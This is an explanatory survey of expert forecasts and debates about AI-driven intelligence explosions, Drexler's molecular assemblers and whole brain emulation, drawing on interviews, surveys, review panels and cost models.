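Computing power was the limit that interviewees raised most often, in eleven interviews. AI researchers have to test new ideas on the same chips that train and run the models. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If small tests can predict what will work at large scale, the limit matters much less. Nobody outside the companies has the data to determine how large the tests need to be.

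Experiments and training also take time. Ord argues that the usual models overlook this, and that the time needed to go round the loop once is crucial. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. That can't happen physically, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. But if no round can take less than three months, there can be at most four a year, however clever the machines become. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a model they have already trained, but it's unclear how much progress that will allow.

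AI may also be much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees made this distinction, and many expected choosing to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was judging ideas, since a model can produce any number of bad ones. There is some evidence for this view. Chan and colleagues note that an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. In a harder test described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" papers that leading AI agents had produced.

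Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, though they are sometimes taken for sceptics about AI itself. They also take the feedback loop seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They object to the idea that superintelligence would remove every other obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. They now argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the machines' abilities will.

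They give medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want researchers to work out how to make testing faster and more efficient.

The argument from institutions is stronger against a sudden tenfold speed-up in technology than against superhuman machines. A slow clinical trial delays a drug but not the training of the next AI model. Chan and colleagues accept much of the point about technology, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not speed it up much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But they also list large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. The argument fits the survey answers fairly well, since respondents gave a tenfold speed-up only a 20% chance within two years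 but 80% within thirty, which is long enough to reform many institutions.

By late 2026, some forecasters thought the loop had begun. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Based on this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027.

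Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but disputed this use of them. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superhuman AI to take much longer often accept that AI research will be automated soon. They doubt the next step, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data to master other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also thought more computing power for experiments probably explained part of the speed-up. These objections seem right to me, but they are reasons to doubt the date, not the eventual outcome.

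### Open letters and individual forecasts

Well-known scientists have also signed public statements about advanced AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed that statement too, alongside politicians, religious leaders and celebrities.

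People rarely ask for a ban on something they think impossible, so the signatures are good evidence that some leading researchers take superhuman AI seriously. But neither statement gives a date or a probability. Someone could sign whether they gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving this century or expected it in five years. A researcher who expected it soon and looked forward to it would probably refuse. There is also no record of how many people read the statements and decided not to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of scientists agree.

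In the 2023 ESPAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10%. Many published AI researchers were therefore concerned about such an outcome, but most thought it unlikely.

Individual forecasts give widely varying dates. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029 and then quickly exceed them. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought machines could take 20 to 50 years to read and reason as fluently as people. The economist Robin Hanson said about a century if brain emulation succeeded, and two to four centuries if it didn't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks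 said well over a hundred years, but he rewrote the question to require machines "as conscious as humans", which may explain some of the difference.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, was one of the few to look far past human level. He observed that computing became ten times cheaper every five years, and expected cheap devices with the raw power of one human brain "soon" and of all ten billion human brains a few decades later. At that rate, going from one brain to ten billion would take ten tenfold increases, or fifty years. His forecast concerns computing power, though, and such devices would still need software that made good use of it.

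The best-known recent forecasts come from two founders of Google DeepMind, and both are about reaching human level. Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence comes after both. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Minimal AGI could fall short even of HLMI, so a headline about "AGI" could easily mislead readers into thinking he had forecast superhuman AI.

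Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He means human-level ability across a broad range of mental work, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. To test for it, he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An AI that passed would match one of the greatest achievements in physics, but it might still be no better than people at most other things.

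## What have scientists said about molecular assemblers?

Several well-informed critics of molecular assemblers accept that some kind of programmable, atomically precise manufacturing is possible in principle, but they doubt that the machines Drexler designed would be of much practical use. The few people who expected assemblers before 2026 were wrong.

### How the machines would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they collide. Chemists control the result by choosing molecules that react in one place and not in others. Drexler wants to control it by bringing two reactive molecules together at a chosen position and angle, and keeping them away from anything else they might react with. He summarised the idea in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular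 assemblers'*.

The article illustrates a single step, in which a device adds a piece of carbon without ever handling a loose atom. The device carries the small, highly reactive piece on its tip and pushes it into a strained double bond between two other carbon atoms, where it sticks. The device then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds still holding the piece to the tip, and pulls away to break the other.

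*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, GiveWell's annotated version of Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, lists target figures from Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, and perform more than a million operations a second. A system of such devices would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

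Given these figures, Drexler needs machines that build machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device adding a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to place them all. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, far too many for people to build. But if the devices could copy themselves, 53 doublings would turn one into more than enough. Drexler's upper limit on the time a production system would take to double itself is also 10,000 seconds, and at that rate 53 doublings would take about six days.

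Drexler expects each step to be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. Even if only one atom in a trillion were misplaced, a kilogram of product would contain 50 trillion errors, so he relies on designs with spare parts that take over when others fail.

The proposal has changed since *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny, free-standing assemblers that could copy themselves. *Nanosystems* describes a "nanofactory" the size of a desktop machine, in which fixed devices make small parts and larger devices join them. Drexler told Smalley that it would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", but critics often continued to attack the earlier design.

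### What living cells prove

Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. Some of those proteins become parts of new ribosomes. Ribosomes therefore show that molecular machines can follow a program, build with atomic precision and help to make more of themselves.

But a ribosome is made of soft material, works in water and makes only chains of amino acids. Drexler's factory would use stiff parts, work without a liquid and make a much wider range of products. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, explained why this matters in a 2005 debate, published by Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) in *Nanotechnology*. The parts of a pump obey Newton's familiar law:

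force = mass × acceleration

For a protein in warm water, inertia hardly matters, and a different law describes the motion:

force = friction × speed + random kicks

The kicks come from water molecules, and the jiggling they cause is called Brownian motion. Muscle depends on this motion, which a mechanical engineer would try to suppress, because collisions with the surrounding water make the muscle protein change shape. Jones also pointed to ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's fuel with an efficiency above 95%. He thought it was so efficient because it exploits the peculiar physics of its surroundings.

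John Storrs Hall, who designed simulated nanomachines at the company Nanorex, drew the opposite lesson from the same enzyme, ATP synthase, which contains an electric motor and a rotating shaft. Cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers, so Hall concluded that the nanoscale is especially good for machinery. The enzyme shows that rotating parts can work at that size, but its parts are floppy, so it doesn't show that stiff parts made of diamond can work.

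### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀, was Drexler's most prominent critic. He explained his two main objections in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. First, he argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat to control a reaction, because they would be made of atoms too. A typical reaction involves 10 or 20 nearby atoms that can each move in three directions, so with 20 atoms the machine would have to control 60 movements. He argued that the fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

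At that time Smalley said that if the finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at its end, "then I think you can do it", though there was no sensible way of telling how long it would take. But four years later, the summary of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gave "never" as the answer to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive.

Drexler replied in his letters that his designs had no such fingers and didn't need them. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping every atom, since the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant to do without water, Smalley wrote, he was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

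Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. He said that chemical groups fixed next to the reacting molecules could reproduce the useful effects of a liquid, and that chemists already had ways of making metals, semiconductors and diamond. Smalley ended the exchange by granting that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause some reaction, but he said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

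This last objection has held up much better than the argument about fingers. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who uses microscopes to move atoms, calls himself a sceptic about molecular manufacturing. But in a 2011 interview that GiveWell quotes, he said that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the proposal, and that single-atom chemistry driven by mechanical force was "demonstrably valid". He doubted that it could be extended to nearly all materials. Metals, for example, are a problem because their atoms move around too much at room temperature.

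Some experimental evidence existed by the time of the 2005 debate. In 1999, Lee and Ho at Cornell University had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and attach it to a single iron atom. They worked at 13 degrees above absolute zero and used an electric current to attach and detach the molecule. Another group had pulled silicon atoms off a silicon surface with a different type of microscope. But Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet pulled a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, which is the most basic step in building diamond machinery.

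Hall said his side had found no showstoppers, by which he meant proof that something couldn't be done. Peter Feibelman, an audience member, replied, "The problem is that there are no showstarters."

### Heat, surfaces and stray molecules

Jones accepts that Drexler understands Brownian motion and surface forces, but thinks they are harder to design around than Drexler's supporters believe. In warm water, molecules constantly hit a tiny machine from every side and make it flex. Surfaces that touch tend to stick together, and in the body proteins stick to almost anything.

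Drexler's answer is to use very stiff materials and keep the surroundings out. At the debate, David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, showed how raw materials might get in. A wheel at the factory's boundary has pockets that fit only the desired molecule, so other molecules stay outside. As the wheel turns, it picks up the desired molecules from the liquid outside and passes them to a conveyor inside, where the machinery controls their position.

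Jones still thought contamination would be a very serious problem. A stray molecule that gets between two moving surfaces can start uncontrolled reactions, driven by the same kind of mechanical force that the factory uses to build things. Most simulations leave this out because they assume perfect surfaces. Forrest agreed that present technology could not keep a system clean enough, but argued that a machine capable of building with atomic precision could be made to keep contamination out. That may be true of later machines, but it doesn't explain how to build the first one.

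Jones set out other problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. The first was whether the tiny gears and cogs in Drexler's designs would keep their shape. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have spent years designing diamond-based assemblers, called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). Their Nanofactory Collaboration keeps a list of unsolved technical problems, which it describes as "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete".

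So the two sides agree on a good deal. Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible, but his strongest point, about the short list of reactions, concerns how many products they could make. Jones's objections concern difficulty. According to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he considers rigid diamond machines at least theoretically feasible but not a practical route to advanced nanotechnology. Difficulty could still defeat the proposal, since an assembler could be possible within a century but have little economic importance. Jones could imagine such machines working in an extreme vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but wrote in 2008 that if they worked only in cold and vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

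### What the review panels concluded

Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) studied the question early for the research organisation RAND, in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*. They concluded that much more research was needed to judge the long-term prospects realistically. They recommended a careful and objective assessment of feasibility, partly to prevent surprises from foreign competitors.

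The most negative assessment came from Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which wrote in 2004 that most of the scientific community believed mechanical, self-replicating nano-robots to be impossible. They cited no survey, which makes the claim less valuable as evidence. According to GiveWell, the relevant passages relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The passages also concerned self-copying robots rather than factories. The same discussion ends with the much weaker claim that such a machine is "well beyond the current state of knowledge", which doesn't imply that it is impossible.

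The National Research Council published the main American assessment in 2006, at the request of Congress. Its official subject was "molecular self-assembly", which normally means molecules arranging themselves without machinery. The council found self-assembly feasible for making materials and devices, and noted that people already used it every day for simple medical sensors. But the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, held that Congress had meant molecular manufacturing, as Christine explains in *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated*.

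The committee also spent four pages on Drexler's proposal. It identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations, but didn't accept them as a reliable guide to what real factories could do. It said nobody could yet reliably predict such factories' speed, error rates or energy efficiency. It suggested that his work might belong to the same tradition as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and modern studies of space elevators. Only the rockets have been built. The committee recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory.

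Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that leaders of the nanotechnology community had tried to prevent the study and then pressed for a negative result. He also said the recommendation had disappeared from the executive summary. This is one side's account, but government money and scientific reputations were at stake. Smalley had campaigned for a national research programme and worried that frightening stories about nanobots would turn the public against it.

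The two panels also made claims about what scientists think that seem to conflict but could both be right. The American committee wrote that "many scientists foresee a long-term future" in which people can build nearly any stable chemical structure from atoms or molecules. Two years earlier, the British panel had written that most scientists thought self-copying nano-robots impossible. The claims are compatible because the American one covers a variety of methods and doesn't require a robot that copies itself. We can't tell from either claim how many scientists believe in assemblers.

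Open Philanthropy's review rested mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT. They generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was feasible in principle, but disagreed about which. Marblestone said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) that the technology appeared compatible with the known laws of physics, but that many of Drexler's specific ideas might turn out to be wrong. Two of the five were leading advocates, and the reviewer disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler. The interviewees' arguments are useful, but five hand-picked people can't show what most scientists think.

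### Dated forecasts

According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler disliked predicting how long people would take to do things, although that was the first thing audiences wanted to know. Other people's dates are scattered through articles and interviews. Elon University's database of predictions includes one from *Wired* in 1993, and Kurzweil gave a date in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003). Smalley's "never" comes from his 2001 article in *Scientific American*. Christine reprinted the three 2006 forecasts from the Australian press, and the rest appear in GiveWell's notes.

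| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired* | 1993 | Computing devices of molecular size around 2015, with the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket | Missed |
| Smalley | 2001 | Never | Not refuted |
| Kurzweil | 2003 | Molecular assembly helping to fight poverty, disease and pollution by the 2020s | Not met so far |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2004 or earlier | A "fabricator" plausible within a decade | Missed |
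| William Price, nanotechnologist | 2006 | Desktop factories possible, but not within 15 years | Correct about the 15 years |
| Chennupati Jagadish, nanotechnologist | 2006 | 30 or 40 years away, if they ever come | Due 2036–2046 |
| Ned Seeman, DNA nanotechnologist | 2006 | "One hundred years from now anything is possible" | Open until 2106 |
| Drexler | 2014 | Hard to rule out within ten years of starting a well-funded, focused programme | Depends on the programme |
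| Phoenix | 2014 | Perhaps as little as ten years after the start of a secret government project | Depends on the project |
| Marblestone | 2014 | Risks such as runaway replicators extremely unlikely within ten years | Correct |
| Moriarty | 2014 | On an optimistic view, small three-dimensional objects built atom by atom in about 30 years; advanced manufacturing extremely unlikely before then | Due about 2044 |

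The two forecasts that have come true so far were both about what would not happen, and "not within ten years" is usually a safe prediction for a machine that nobody knows how to build. The Center's forecast was weaker than a prediction, since something can be plausible and still not happen. Jones objected at the time that a decade would be highly implausible even if scientists already knew everything they needed to.

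Drexler's forecast is harder to judge because it depends on money and organisation. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort of the kind he had in mind, so the ten years had not begun. Until one begins, the forecast can stay at ten years indefinitely without being wrong. It gives some indication of how difficult Drexler thinks the engineering is, but very little of when assemblers will arrive.

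Most of the academic scientists who gave dates expected molecular assemblers to take decades. This roughly agrees with Bainbridge's survey, whose contributors gave a median date of 2050 for useful molecular machines. But the table includes only people whom journalists or researchers happened to ask, and a chemist who dismissed the idea would have had little reason to publish a date.

### Two surveys that came close

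In July 2008 participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report these medians, among others:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
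| The worst single nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

A participant who gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing a million people by 2100 must have given them at least a 25% chance of existing by then, since they can't kill anyone until they exist. The group also thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than superintelligent AI to kill that many people.

The poll is weak evidence, though. It was informal, and its participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. The organisers don't report how many answered. They also left out blank answers, while acknowledging that some of these may have meant zero. If 40 people gave nanotechnology weapons a median of 25% and another 40 left the question blank because they considered such weapons impossible, counting the blanks as zeros would bring the median close to zero.

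A 1997 survey for the National Research Council's *Visionary Manufacturing Challenges for 2020* (1998) touched on atom-by-atom construction. It was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's results in between. First, 181 manufacturing experts answered open questions about manufacturing in 2020. The organisers turned the answers into a list of 25 technologies, and 164 people then picked the most important.

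One item was small-scale fabrication technology, with "atom-by-atom fabrication of assemblies" and microscopic machines as examples. It received 32 votes and tied for ninth place, while adaptable factories came first with 86. "Assemblies" here means finished products made of several parts, not assemblers. The experts were choosing priorities rather than predicting dates, and those who voted for this item may have had microscopic machines in mind. The survey therefore doesn't show whether they expected assemblers by 2020 or at all. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of chemists, whose opinion would be the most useful.

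### Where the research stands

Researchers disagree about the best route to assemblers. Moriarty prefers microscopes that move atoms one at a time. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone prefer to start with biological materials such as DNA and proteins, which can fold themselves into useful shapes. Drexler has sketched a kind of 3D printer that would work in liquid and build from these materials, moving its printing head about a nanometre at a time. He hopes to use soft machines like this to build harder ones, and eventually the dry factory. But Jones thinks it is completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones.

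The biological route has made the most progress in recent years. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Better design tools should help anyone trying to build molecular machines, but a designed protein would be only one part of a programmable factory.

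Marblestone told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that the signs of progress to watch for were building larger structures with the same precision, using a wider range of materials, and eventually programming tiny factories to make different products. At the time, researchers were working with structures a few tens of nanometres across and depended on DNA, which was expensive even in small amounts. Marblestone expected important advances to come a few years apart. Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that, barring a secret project, someone following the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised.

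Any forecast depends partly on why progress has been slow. Drexler blames misunderstandings and a lack of coordinated effort. The US nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, none of it for a focused attempt at his goal, while the Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. Jones mainly blames the difficulty of the science, and argues that much of the mainstream research bears directly on Drexler's designs.

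A large programme could bring assemblers much closer if Drexler is right, but money would help less if Jones is right. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could bring large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades, but this also depends on who is right. AI could speed up design and simulation enormously, but researchers would still have to find out in the laboratory which reactions work and whether the machines stay clean.

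## When do neuroscientists think a brain could be emulated?

In 2024, three researchers surveyed neuroscientists about whole brain emulation. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of emulating a human brain by about 2125. Respondents were split over whether anyone could, even in theory, decode long-term memories from a preserved brain. The researchers didn't ask whether an emulation would be conscious.

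### How it would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the engineering needed to emulate a brain, following a two-day workshop in Oxford. In its main plan, which destroys the brain, technicians would preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into pieces and scan them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's participants wanted images showing details as small as 5 nanometres, taken from slices 50 nanometres thick. At one byte for each block of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, a scan of a 1.3-litre brain would fill about a billion terabytes.

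Software then traces every fibre from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, to produce a wiring map, or connectome. But an image of a synapse doesn't directly show how strongly it passes on a signal, or how that strength changes with learning. Researchers have to infer both from the synapse's appearance and from experiments on living tissue. Only then can a computer simulate the brain, along with a body and surroundings.

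Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that the right parts, connected in the right way, would produce the right behaviour even if nobody understood how the whole brain thinks. This requires a level of detail below which the details stop mattering. For example, a program can imitate an old computer by copying what its chips did to ones and zeros, without modelling the electric currents. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny movements affect large ones, and emulation won't work if brains are the same in this respect.

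Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish several degrees of success. A basic emulation would show a range of normal brain activity, such as sleeping and waking patterns. A better one would have all the behaviour and learning ability of its species. An emulation of an individual would also keep most of that individual's memories and skills. They mostly set aside whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

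### Who answered the survey

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie recruited two groups for the 2024 survey reported in *What are memories made of?* (2025). The first group had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 33 of the 273 people reached replied (12.1%). The second had work listed between 2022 and 2024 at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 people replied (7.3%). The engram researchers received $75 for finishing the survey and the others received $20.

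The organisers have a stake in the results. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, which preserves people after death, and that McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation. The research association CryoDAO, which has Kendziorra on its board, funded the work. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why people should abolish death, and openly admits to wanting brain preservation to work in Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*

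The survey invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to reply, and the organisers published the questions and raw answers. But 82 of the 312 respondents didn't finish, and people who found the later questions silly may have been more likely to give up. The organisers compared those who finished with those who stopped after the opening questions and found no significant differences in age, education or number of publications, though this doesn't show whether the two groups held different opinions.

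### What a preserved brain would contain

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that the physical basis of long-term memory consists mainly of "lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and ensembles of synaptic strengths", not of molecular details. Fewer (45.6%) agreed that scientists could in principle read at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a snapshot of an animal's entire brain down to its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

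So at least a quarter thought memories are stored mainly in the connections but did not agree that a snapshot would be enough to read a memory. These views are consistent, because a record can be complete but unreadable. Nearly half of respondents thought that reading a memory might also require measuring changes in brain activity, and 43% thought it might require information about the animal's experiences and mental states. An emulation might avoid part of this problem, since a computer can run a copy of a memory that nobody has decoded.

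In answer to another question, a majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biological molecules, so the 70.5% doesn't mean that most neuroscientists think a wiring map would be enough. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse well but reveal much less about its chemistry.

The organisers then asked respondents to give probabilities on the assumption that a brain had been perfectly preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. This method locks the brain's proteins in place with chemicals and then stores the brain at a very low temperature. For the two emulation questions, success meant an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain".

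| What would be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Emulating an animal from a detailed map of its brain, plus recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| Emulating it from a complete map, plus detailed recordings from its own brain cells | 62% |

The often-quoted 40% figure therefore assumes perfect preservation and extensive knowledge of the species. A real brain can deteriorate badly between death and preservation.

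### Two camps and one median

The median estimate of the probability that memories could be decoded was 41%, but few respondents gave an answer close to that. The answers had two peaks, near 10% and 75%, and a statistical test supported this pattern.

A median can be misleading when answers cluster around two values. If 51 people answer 10% and 49 answer 75%, the median is 10%, but if two people switch from the lower answer to the higher one, it jumps to 75%. The survey's answers were more spread out, so its median fell between the peaks. Even so, adding the much smaller engram group, whose median was 30%, to the COSYNE group lowered the median from 50% to 41%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that memory specialists are more optimistic.

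The two camps may reflect an old dispute about whether memories are stored in stable synapses or in changing patterns of activity. *What makes memories last*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a "conceptual chasm" and suggests that differing definitions may be partly responsible. The best evidence for stable storage comes from operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients keep their long-term memories, so those memories can't depend on continuous activity.

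When researchers chill mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, many of the tiny spines that receive signals disappear, then grow back in the same places when the neurons warm up. If memories survive this, something besides the positions of the spines at one moment must help preserve them, and a scan might have to capture it.

Respondents didn't seem to realise how divided they were. The organisers also asked them to guess other neuroscientists' answers, and those who gave high probabilities tended to expect everyone else to do the same.

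### The dates

For each species, the organisers asked when there "will have existed a whole brain emulation of at least one member". Respondents named the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

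The reported date of 2125 for emulating a human brain is correct but very approximate. Respondents had to pick the nearest year from a short list, and the options on either side were 2095 and 2150. Someone who expected an emulation in 2112 or 2135 would have chosen 2125.

The typical respondent was therefore undecided about whether emulation will be possible within a century. The survey asked when an emulation would exist, which is a harder test than when one would become feasible. About one respondent in ten gave less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain.

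The answers aren't very consistent with each other. The median respondent was 90% confident that a human brain would be emulated by 2200, but gave only a 62% chance that this would be possible even in theory from a complete map and detailed recordings of the same brain. Some respondents may have been thinking of other methods, such as scanning a living brain with devices that don't exist yet. But many probably hadn't thought much about the subject. Even on the more familiar question of whether memories are stored in connections, some who agreed added that this was "wild speculation".

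### Dates from models

Sandberg and Bostrom instead estimated how much computing power an emulation needs and when people could afford it. Both depend on how detailed the emulation must be. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected the required level of detail to be in the first three rows of this table. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

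| What the model includes | Operations per second | If supercomputer trends continue | If ordinary computer trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also electrical currents within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the chemicals of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Also proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every individual molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

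The second row shows how the method works. The model divides the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments and updates each one 10,000 times a second, at a cost of 1,000 operations per update:

10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²² operations per second

A supercomputer had reached 10¹⁵ in 2008. At one tenfold increase every 3.7 years, the remaining seven increases take about 26 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the second row is enough. On the slower trend, this would take a project with about $1 billion, which could buy the computing power in 2049. These dates are only for computing power and don't take into account whether anyone will be able to scan a brain.

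Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the missing parts. In this model, an emulation needs affordable computing power, a working scanner and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a program, and it arrives when the last of these does. Since these dates are uncertain, Sandberg had a computer draw them at random 100,000 times from ranges he thought plausible. Of the runs that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080.

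In 20% of the runs, computing power levelled off too soon to produce an emulation. Counting those runs, the chance of an emulation reaches 50% in about 2072. An older set of data on computer prices gave an earlier median, 2059, among the runs that succeeded, but 51% of the runs never produced an emulation, so the overall chance never reached 50%.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, a comment on the earlier version, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the model made the cost of computing stop falling by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a steady exponential trend instead, the median date for emulation moved later, to 2115, because that trend followed the slow long-run improvement in computers rather than the faster improvement after 2000.

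That is close to the neuroscientists' 2125, but the agreement means little because a different curve through similar data gives a date half a century earlier. Sandberg recommends taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is useful for working out what those guesses imply, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

### Worms, flies and mice in 2026

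In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. The obvious candidate is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and a wiring map from 1986. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, scientists have been trying to simulate it for more than 25 years. Models now reproduce some of its behaviours, but The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm as a test bed for a "first actual attempt" at building a brain model from complete data on the brain's molecules, wiring and activity.

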